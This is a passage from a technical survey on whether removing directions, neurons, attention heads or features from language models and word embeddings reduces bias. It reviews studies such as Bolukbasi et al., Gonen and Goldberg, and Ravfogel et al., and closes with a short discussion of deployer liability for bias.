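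The right replacement also depends on which property needs fixing. Suppose a head pushes a model towards agreeing with its user by between 0 and 4 units, depending on the prompt, and by 2 on average. Replacing the head's output with its average leaves a push of 2 on every prompt, so the overall rate of agreement may hardly change. Replacing it with zero would remove the push, but with a greater risk of disruption. Optimal ablation doesn't solve this, because it picks the constant that keeps the outputs closest to the original model's, including the unwanted agreement. The choice matters less for a gap between groups, because any constant is the same for Jamal as for Hunter, so the head can no longer pass on a difference between them.

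### Deleting a direction at the last layer

At the last layer there are no later layers to react, so the effect of an ablation has an exact formula. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, derive it for models that use a common form of rescaling. If ℓ is the list of original logits, deleting a direction changes it to

τ(ℓ − √d · κ · f)

where d is the number of activations per token. The list f gives the amount by which the direction raises or lowers each token's score, and it is the same for every input. The number κ is the cosine of the angle between the current activation and the direction, so it does vary with the input. Deleting a direction therefore always moves the same tokens in the same proportions, and only the size and sign of the shift vary.

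The factor τ comes from the rescaling and equals 1/√(1 − κ²). It never changes which token has the top score, but it widens the differences between scores, as a lower temperature does. If κ is 0.5, τ is about 1.15, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.87. So deleting a direction can make outputs a little less varied, whatever the direction represents.

Ideally, κ would be zero on text unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. But last-layer activations cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin, and a direction computed in the standard way often overlaps with it. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, Dang and Ngo found an average κ of −0.28 on ordinary prompts, so the edit altered those too. Centered ablation first subtracts the shared part from the direction, which brought that average to zero. If the edit shifts the token scores by more than their natural spread,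 the model picks the same few tokens at every step and the text becomes repetitive.

The formula also implies that deleting one direction at this layer cannot remove a behaviour without side effects if the behaviour's activations have only a small cosine with every direction that spares ordinary text. Raising the strength of the deletion multiplies the wanted and unwanted shifts by the same factor. This limit would be a problem for traits spread thinly over a whole text.

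### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to edit a behaviour is where the network produces it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence (such as "Paris") until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer instead.

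Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and that adding where each fact was located raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. In variants of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, location was at best a weak guide to how well an edit worked. An edit can therefore change an output without targeting the place where the fact was located, but its success is poor evidence that the edited part caused the original behaviour.

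Later work suggests why. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

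Searching for the part responsible for a behavior can mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A claim to have found a "bias head" is much stronger if the same search finds nothing comparable in a random network.

### Why steering works for some concepts

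Steering can be used without settling whether a part is necessary, but its results vary widely between concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests a simple explanation, that steering works better when activations with and without the target behaviour are more clearly separated. It uses six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, the researchers divided the squared distance between the average activations with and without the behaviour by the variance within the two sets. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation.

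In simulated activations where the true direction of the concept was known, the ratio mostly reflected how closely the computed steering vector matched that direction. So steering may often fail because the vector is a poor estimate, not because the concept has no direction. However, the evidence is correlational and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions.

Differences between inputs are harder to predict. A second measure in the same study, almost as good as the first, is how closely the individual pairs of activations align with the average vector. If the pairs point in scattered directions, their average should work for some inputs and not others, which would help explain why steering sometimes shifts behaviour the wrong way. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the next layer also hinders steering by cancelling part of what a steering vector adds. In their experiments, this cancellation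 began to weaken only when they more than doubled a layer's contribution. That might explain why some researchers had to amplify a feature to ten times its highest natural value, but nobody has tested the link directly.

### Would tidier neurons make removal easier?

Much of the pessimism about removing parts came from the belief that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this belief rests on misread evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

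Other results support this. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026).

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Clean units can also have messy connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly separated features would have to communicate through a limited number of shared dimensions, so the connections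 between them would still overlap.

The case that neurons are mostly readable now looks fairly strong, because several teams reached that conclusion by different methods. But a neuron with one clear function can serve many purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both for the fourth Gospel's author and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Ablating it to suppress one of these facts would also weaken the other.

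A population-level fault may not be the function of any single neuron. A 20-dollar gap between two groups of sellers could be the sum of 10-cent contributions from 200 neurons, each with a clear and useful role such as recognising surnames or estimating what a buyer can afford. Ablating ten would close one dollar of the gap, before any self-repair, and ablating all 200 would remove all of their useful functions.

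Readable neurons would still help when a fault has a dedicated mechanism, because researchers could find that mechanism faster and predict the side effects of removing it. These neurons also provide ready-made steering vectors, which Shone and Dunlap found to work about as well as trained ones. But when Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, they found that the training had reused neuron functions from pretraining. When a fault arises this way, there is no new part for researchers to remove.

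## What did removing the gender direction from word embeddings achieve?

The first full trial of removal was in 2016, on word embeddings, which today's language models have largely replaced. A word embedding gives every word one fixed list of numbers, called its vector. A program learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and differences between vectors often match relationships between words, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near "queen".

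Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. In an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, the best completion of "he is to doctor as she is to..." was "nurse". The vector for "nurse" is fairly close to both "woman" and "man", since nurses are people. The bias is in the difference between those two distances, which makes it a kind of group gap.

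### Taking out the direction

Their method has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. They took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation in these differences.
2. Neutralise. For every word w that should have no gender, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along g, leaving w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to its original length. They exempted 6,449 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother".
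3. Equalise. For pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, they replaced everything except the gender component with the pair's average, and made the two gender components equal and opposite.

After debiasing, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", because the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction and "babysit" has no component in that direction. The method guarantees this for every neutral word and every equalised pair. One drawback is that "grandfather" loses meanings that "grandmother" lacks, as in grandfathering a regulation.

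Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best he–she analogies from the embedding before and after removing the gender direction, and showed them to crowd workers. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

They also described an indirect bias between words that should both be gender-neutral. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because text associates both with women. After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is due to gender, so they offered this only as a promising example.

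### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that indirect bias was the larger problem and that the edit had left most of it in place. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit and about 50% expected by chance.

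In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25% on the original vectors and 88.88% on the edited ones. They repeated both tests on an embedding that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Clustering was 85.6% accurate, and the classifier was 96.53% accurate.

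Removing the gender direction changed little because it makes up only a small part of a typical occupation word's vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.08, ignoring sign, between 327 occupation words and the gender direction. For a word with that cosine, the direction accounts for 0.08², or about 0.6%, of the vector's squared length, so deleting it moves the word only slightly relative to other neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

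It is debatable how much of this clustering is bias. Among the most male-biased words were "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and among the most female-biased were "bra" and "breastfeeding". A clustering algorithm could separate many of these by topic, and a good embedding should keep sports words together. Gonen and Goldberg were concerned about how a later system could use such clusters. For example, a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs without using the gender direction. They concluded that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

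### Removing directions until none is left

A year later, Gonen and Goldberg helped develop a method to address their own criticism. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which uses the data, rather than a list of word pairs, to find the directions to remove. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then removes the direction the classifier uses. It repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until no linear classifier can predict gender better than guessing.

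On GloVe word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared.

Other traces of gender remained. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used now did no better than chance, but a small neural network still identified gender correctly 85% of the time. A profession's original bias also still correlated with the bias of its neighbours, though the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

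Ravfogel and colleagues also tested their method on a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, of the kind later used to test LEACE. For each of 28 occupations, they measured the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined the 28 gaps into one typical gap by taking their root mean square. They tried three ways of turning a biography into numbers.

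| Input to the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Typical gap before | Typical gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Sum of word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT activations | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

In this application, removal roughly halved the gap with both word vectors and BERT, but lowered accuracy by five to six points. Training the gender classifier on biographies from a single occupation in each round probably helped. This was meant to avoid leaving gender detectable within occupations, as chest tubes were within each diagnosis in He and colleagues' X-rays.

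Removing an attribute reduced accuracy more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with the label being predicted. In an experiment on classifying tweets as happy or sad, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. At 50%, removing dialect information reduced the gap between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 and accuracy from 84% to 67%.

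Most of the rounds may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that deleting one direction, based on the difference between the two groups' averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do and disturbs the other words less. LEACE later proved that making the averages equal is enough to hide gender from linear classifiers. The 2022 paper also gives reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias, because most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

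### Does bias inside an embedding predict bias in use?

Much of this research assumed that reducing bias in an embedding would also reduce it in the systems that use the embedding. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it.

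They measured bias within the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether career words are closer to male words than family words are. They trained embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made more and less biased versions by either removing selected sentences from the training text or moving selected word vectors together or apart after training. They then built an application on each version and measured how much its precision and recall differed between groups.

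One application was coreference resolution in English, or working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system is more likely to misidentify who was screaming than if the pronoun were "he". The other applications were hate speech detectors in English and Spanish. The Spanish tests covered bias against migrants as well as gender bias.

They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, but with fastText the correlation was not significant. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when they edited the finished vectors and negative when they edited the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation in any condition.

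This result is stronger evidence against the measure than against removing a direction, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test direction removal. They left out methods like Bolukbasi's because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that such methods leave a word's neighbours in place. They therefore expected those methods to improve WEAT scores without changing how the applications behaved.

### Matching the two measures

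In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics in the comparison had mostly measured different biases. One of the WEAT word lists measures whether maths words are closer to male words than arts words are. The coreference test measures whether a system tends to treat physicians as men and secretaries as women. An embedding could easily have one of these biases without the other.

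Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting, taking the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. For coreference, the correlation rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91, for both algorithms. For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. They suggest that the positions of individual words matter less there because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

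This reply largely succeeds for coreference, where the matched WEAT score closely tracked the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. But the two did not reach zero together, which a correlation can't show. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. Closing the gap would have required further editing.

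### A test on language models

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues asked a similar question about three small language models, from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026). For their internal measure, they compared the probabilities of the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", where the possible answers were "women" and "men". The two probabilities should be equal.

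Ordinary unlearning, which trains the model away from the stereotypical answer and towards the other one, overshot. Gemma's probability for the stereotypical answer fell from 0.81 to 0.00, and Phi's from 0.71 to 0.01, so both models ended up with a larger bias in the opposite direction. Overshooting is a familiar problem when the target rate is 0.5. Arzaghi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two answers' probabilities. Their method, which retrains the model towards a balance without deleting any part of it, reduced the average difference by 85 to 93%.

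They then fine-tuned each model to make decisions about people's employment, income or credit from tabular data. Gender gaps narrowed in 23 of 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three fairness measures). In sign tests, demographic parity and equalised odds improved significantly, but the accuracy gap did not. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The improvements were often small, however. On the income data, the gap between the shares of men and women whom the models predicted to be high earners fell by only 2 to 3%, for example from 0.313 to 0.303 with Gemma. The models are fine-tuned on records in which men and women differ, so balancing their earlier associations could remove only part of the gap. On the credit data, Llama's equalised-odds gap widened from 0.130 to 0.240. The study therefore supports the claim that internal changes can help later decisions, but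 the size of the internal improvement was a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Arzaghi and colleagues say they did not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between the two.

### Gaps that come back

Measuring only the application can also miss bias. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased the application's training data instead of the embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict occupations from biographies. When they used the original data, the model's performance gap between men and women in an occupation had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in it. When they discarded biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation fell to 0.32.

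Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer, on the original data. The correlation rose back to 0.70. Training on the balanced data had mainly stopped the last layer from using gender, while the gender information stayed in the activations below. A measure of how easily a classifier could extract gender from those activations had hardly changed, a sign that the gap could return.

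Across their coreference models, extractability also accounted for much more of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences than a WEAT-style score did (82% versus 25%). After retraining, the figures were 71% and 0.5%. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that many internal bias scores for other BERT-type models disagree with one another and depend heavily on the choice of words and sentence templates. They recommend avoiding embedding-based scores and testing fairness in applications.

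That advice is right for deciding whether a removal has worked. A score that the removal sets to zero by construction is not evidence that it worked. An independent internal score is useful only once someone has shown that it tracks the gap in the application. Internal tests are better for estimating whether a closed gap will stay closed when someone retrains the model or uses it for another task.

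## Does cutting out neurons, attention heads or features linked to bias remove the bias?

Researchers have closed a racial gap in a language model by cutting out neurons, but only on the prompts they had used to choose those neurons. On other prompts, similar cuts closed less of the gap. In several other experiments, removing components that seemed responsible for a bias made it worse.

### Pruning neurons to close a price gap

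The clearest success comes from Ma and colleagues, who worked on the lower offers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggests for sellers with Black-associated names. They chose the neurons to prune in three steps:

1. For one product, they ran the prompt with each of 64 names. They scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the weights that carry its output onward, and added this up over the prompt's tokens.
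2. They averaged each neuron's scores over the Black-associated names and over the white-associated names, which gave two rankings.
3. They pruned every neuron that was in the top 40% of the first ranking but not in the top 35% of the second.

The researchers scored each attention head by the highest attention weight from any later token to the name. They pruned the heads that ranked in the top 40 for Black-associated names but not in the top 5 for white-associated ones.

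They tested the cuts on ten products under three conditions. In the first, they chose which components to prune using the same prompt they tested. In the second, they pruned for each product only the components that the method had picked for all nine other products. In the third, they pruned the components that the method had picked for every one of nine prompts on unrelated questions, such as how many hours a week a person should spend on pottery or what hourly rate to expect for tax preparation. The table gives the average standardised gap, where a negative number means lower offers for Black-named sellers.

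| Pruned | Before pruning | Chosen on the same prompt | Chosen on other products | Chosen in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | −0.59 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Attention heads | −0.59 | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.57 |

Pruning didn't break the model on this task, since at least 98% of its answers stayed within the range of prices it had suggested before. Ma and colleagues did not test its other abilities. A standardised gap can shrink just because the offers become noisier, but they found the same pattern with a measure that compares the two groups' whole distributions of offers.

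They concluded that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. As further evidence, they reported that only 12 to 16% of the neurons their method picked in other contexts were also picked for a given product.

### How many neurons is that?

The "component" in this experiment is very large. If one list holds 40% of the neurons and the other holds 35%, at least 5% of all neurons are on the first list but not the second. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, and 5% of those is about 23,000.

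The rule would select that 5% even if race made no difference to the model. If the two rankings were identical, it would pick the neurons ranked between 35% and 40%, which are moderately important and rank the same for both groups. So the pruned set probably includes many neurons unrelated to the gap. This also makes the overlap of 12 to 16% hard to interpret, because two random sets would share about 5% of their members if each contained 5% of the neurons, but about 15% if each contained 15%.

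The comparison between contexts has a confound. Ma and colleagues pruned only the neurons that the method picked on all nine prompts, and fewer neurons meet that condition when the prompts are more varied. As they acknowledge, the cross-context pruning altered the model least. It closed 37% of the gap, against 66% for the neurons chosen on other products, but some of that difference may come from pruning less rather than from pruning the wrong neurons. Pruning sets of equal size would settle this.

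They also chose the 40% and 35% thresholds after comparing 66 combinations, and they tested only products with unusually large gaps. With 64 names and 100 answers for each, gaps this large can't be due to chance. But the results provide little evidence about prompts where the gap was already small, and where the same cut might push the model too far the other way.

### Removing features without removing recognition

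In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove a model's stereotypes about occupations while keeping its ability to recognise, for example, that a name is typically Hispanic. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, lists of eight names or eight occupations and told it to label each item with a race, a gender or a level of education.

For names, they counted correct answers. For occupations, they compared the model's labels with a reference distribution, which was equal shares for race and gender and official US statistics for education. Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

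KL = P₁ log(P₁/R₁) + P₂ log(P₂/R₂) + …

where P₁ is the share of answers with the first label and R₁ is that label's share in the reference distribution. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The published scores appear to be in bits, because some of those for race would be impossibly high with natural logarithms. In bits, the maximum for four races is 2, which means that the model always gives an occupation the same race.

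They chose sparse-autoencoder features to ablate in four ways:

- Attribution picks the 100 features in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer.
- Correlation picks the 100 features in each layer whose activity best tracks a demographic label.
- Intersection keeps only features that are on both lists.
- Non-overlap keeps the attribution features that are not on the correlation list.

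| Bias in labelling occupations | Features ablated | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Attribution | 0.910 | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race | Intersection | 0.910 | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Gender | Attribution | 0.686 | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Education | Attribution | 1.692 | 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education | Correlation | 1.692 | 1.172 | −30.7% |

Ablating the attribution features raised the effective number of races the model gave each occupation from about 2.1 to 2.6, out of four. Its accuracy at recognising race from names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Shan and Mueller had expected the intersection features to represent bias most precisely, because those features both track race and influence the answer. But ablating them reduced the effective number to about 1.2, meaning the model gave most occupations a single race almost every time.

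One result suggests that removing features found on one task can reduce bias on another. Removing the attribution features for race found on the name task reduced bias about occupations by 34%, while removing those found on the occupation task itself reduced it by 23%.

For gender, the effective number rose only from 1.24 to 1.28 out of 2, so nearly all the stereotyping remained. Ablating the gender features worked better on Winogender, which tests whether the model can work out who a pronoun refers to. Attribution ablation raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on sentences where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation, and it raised overall accuracy slightly.

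Accuracy improved on a more natural task, but that doesn't show which features caused the bias. The intersection and non-overlap sets share no features by definition, yet ablating either one raised accuracy on the same hard sentences to between 78% and 79%. Either many different features support the stereotype, or some of the benefit comes from the procedure itself and would appear with almost any set. Ablating random features could distinguish these explanations.

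### When the answers pile up

For education, where the target is something other than equal shares, attribution ablation concentrated the model's answers on "Bachelor's" regardless of the occupation. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". The model had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but after the ablation it always gave them a bachelor's. It had given counsellors a master's 75% of the time, but afterwards it gave them a bachelor's 86% of the time and only a high school education the rest of the time.

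The ablated features apparently carried information about what each job requires. Without that information, the model gave its most common answer, which matches the statistics for an occupation only by chance.

Ablating the correlation features brought the model's outputs closer to official statistics on average, but not for every occupation. The model had given all lawyers a doctorate, but after the ablation it gave 43% a doctorate and 29% only a bachelor's, although American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree.

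The effects on race bias were just as uneven. Ablating the attribution features lowered the score by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. As described earlier, the same edit can affect different contexts by different amounts.

But the scores for single occupations are rough. Each occupation appeared in only eight lists, so its distribution comes from at most eight answers. One or two different answers could explain the janitor's increase, while the engineer's decrease would take at least three. With so few answers, even a model that picked races at random would score about 0.3 on average instead of 0. The model also always gave its most likely answer, so its answers for an occupation varied only because the other words on the list did.

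The main result for race reversed when the model had to write the label before the occupation instead of after it. Every ablation then increased race bias and reduced accuracy on names. Shan and Mueller found that the most influential features in the original format responded to things like dates, numbers, programming syntax and scientific terms. They interpret these as signs of formality that the model links to competence, and through competence to race. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model follow a strict output format. Ablating attribution features made the outputs less well formed on average, though hardly at all in the best result for race.

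### Why removal can increase bias

A component that responds to race or religion may push the model towards a stereotype or away from it. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) encountered this problem with three models of up to 3 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as one about a Christian applying for a job and one about a Muslim, and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two. They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the top-ranked neurons.

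Martra and colleagues found that zeroing neurons linked to bias did not reliably remove it. Bias fell in some cases and rose in others, and it could change direction as they zeroed more neurons. They explain that their ranking used only the size of each neuron's response, so it mixed neurons that promote a stereotype with neurons that counteract it. The cuts did little other damage, and Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.5% of its average performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

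Choosing neurons by the direction of their effect may work better. Martra and colleagues cite a study by Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons that pushed BERT models towards a particular stereotyped completion. Zeroing one to three neurons per stereotype consistently made the models less confident in that completion. This is encouraging for removing narrow associations, but a model could have thousands of them.

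Ablating a feature can have an unexpected effect even when the feature has a clear label. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. Of 139 features in Llama-3.1-8B with published descriptions, 123 matched the social category they were selected for. The researchers then ablated features one at a time and measured bias on a separate test. About 62% of the effects were reductions, most of them small. For stereotypes about disability, ablation increased bias on average in Llama but reduced it in Gemma.

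The average effect also depended on the autoencoder. It changed from −0.055 to almost exactly zero when Tumurchuluun and colleagues used a different autoencoder on the same Llama model. Across four sets of features, between 6 and 18% of features had a stable effect across languages, and none had a stable effect across social categories. Features with small, noisy effects are unlikely to pass this test, so finding none that were stable across social categories is weaker evidence against general features than it seems.

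*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that ablating individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotypes. The paper attributes this to neurons that mix unrelated concepts and suggests trying autoencoder features instead. Researchers now disagree about how common such neurons are, and Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function. Ablating single autoencoder features has not worked much better, so each neuron or feature may contribute only a little to the stereotype.

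### Searching for the best heads to cut

Some researchers try many cuts and keep those that give the best fairness score, without first identifying which parts are biased. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, attached trainable on/off switches to blocks of weights in BERT's attention heads. They kept the weights fixed and trained the switches to make gendered words, such as "man", unrelated to stereotyped ones, such as "doctor".

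Training switched off blocks in many heads, but never more than 8 of the 144 heads completely. If the bias had been in only a few heads, training should have switched those heads off completely. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that the bias is spread across many heads. With the smallest blocks, the model's stereotype score fell from 62.8 to around 50, the ideal, but its average score on a set of language tests fell from 79.3 to between 62 and 68. A model that can't tell a stereotyped sentence from its opposite would also score 50, so part of the improvement in the stereotype score may come from lost language ability rather than reduced bias.

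Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, pruned attention heads from models that generate text. They had each model continue sentences such as "Hi, I'm a gay father" and rated the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier. Their bias score is the sum of the differences between each group's toxicity and the average across all groups. They removed heads one at a time to measure each head's effect on the score. They then kept the heads that mattered most for predicting text and, from the rest, pruned those that increased bias the most. Gender bias fell in every model, by amounts ranging from 8% in Llama 2 to 39.5% in a small GPT-Neo model.

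Zayed and colleagues point out that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects. Dasu, ur Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, therefore searched over combinations of heads. Testing one combination on Llama-2-7B took about 13 minutes, so they trained small networks to predict the results, using tests of tens of thousands of pruned versions of each model. They then used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse combination to avoid getting stuck. In GPT-J-6B, gender bias fell by 40.8%, from 0.446 to 0.264. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.7 to 13.2.

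Pruning random heads also reduced the bias score. For GPT-2, the best random cut lowered it from 0.402 to 0.292, compared with 0.255 for the search. For the smallest GPT-Neo model, the best random cut gave a lower bias score than the search (0.168 against 0.241), but it raised perplexity from 36 to 54,000,000, so the model was producing gibberish. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless text gets a low bias score.

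Damage to the model doesn't explain all of the reduction in bias. In the larger GPT-Neo model, removing the parts chosen by the search lowered bias from 0.435 to 0.285 with little loss of predictive ability, while the best random removal lowered it only to 0.406.

Dasu and colleagues also found that pruning for gender bias reduced bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models, by up to 65%. A general fall in toxicity could explain this without any shared "bias heads", so the result may not conflict with the evidence that bias depends on context. If pruning made a model's text half as toxic for every group, the differences between groups would also halve, even though the ratios between them would stay the same.

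On other tests, removing parts of a model tends to make bias worse. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) tested three pruning methods, including random pruning, on questions whose correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell, and found that pruning increased bias. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) modified a common pruning method to account for pairs of prompts about different demographic groups. This consistently reduced the bias that pruning had added, a more modest aim than removing the original model's bias.

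### What a successful search shows about where bias lies

A successful search proves that some smaller version of the network has a better fairness score, but not that the bias was in the parts the search removed. Suppose five heads contribute +5, +3, +1, −1 and −2 dollars to a price gap, for a total of 6 dollars, and their effects simply add up. Cutting the +5 and +1 heads brings the gap to zero. So does cutting the +5, +3 and −2 heads, even though the −2 head was reducing the gap.

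After either cut, the remaining heads still respond to race, but their effects cancel out on the test prompts. The gap can return on prompts where the heads contribute in different proportions. There are so many possible cuts that a search can easily find some that close the gap only through such a coincidence.

Zayed and colleagues tested on new prompts, which guards against a cut that works only on particular sentences. It doesn't guard against a cut that improves the bias score without making the model fairer, for example by making it produce gibberish. The claim that bias is located in particular heads would be more convincing if repeated searches found the same heads, and if random cuts that damaged the model's language ability equally left the bias in place.

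Someone who only wants a fairer model for a known use may not need to know where the bias is. Searching for parts to remove is then reasonable, as long as the tests resemble that use and include a separate check on text quality.

### Should responsibility rest with deployers?

Ma and colleagues argue from their results that the law should hold deployers responsible for bias, at least as part of a wider approach. Developers train general-purpose models, and deployers use them for something specific, such as screening job applicants. The best results came from cuts made for a particular context, so the paper argues that deployers can fix bias more effectively. If a few "bias neurons" caused bias everywhere, the developer could remove them once for everybody.

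Ma and colleagues therefore support the emphasis in the European Union's AI Act on duties for those who put models to high-risk uses. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case in which the court agreed that a company selling software to screen job applicants could be liable for discrimination, just as an employer can. They doubt that extending liability to the developer of a general model underneath such software would be as effective, unless that developer could get data about the specific use.

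Somebody has to measure bias where the model is in use, because a developer can't anticipate every prompt and may have no access to the private data that a proper test needs. The uneven results for engineers and janitors support this, since an average over occupations would hide some of the harm.

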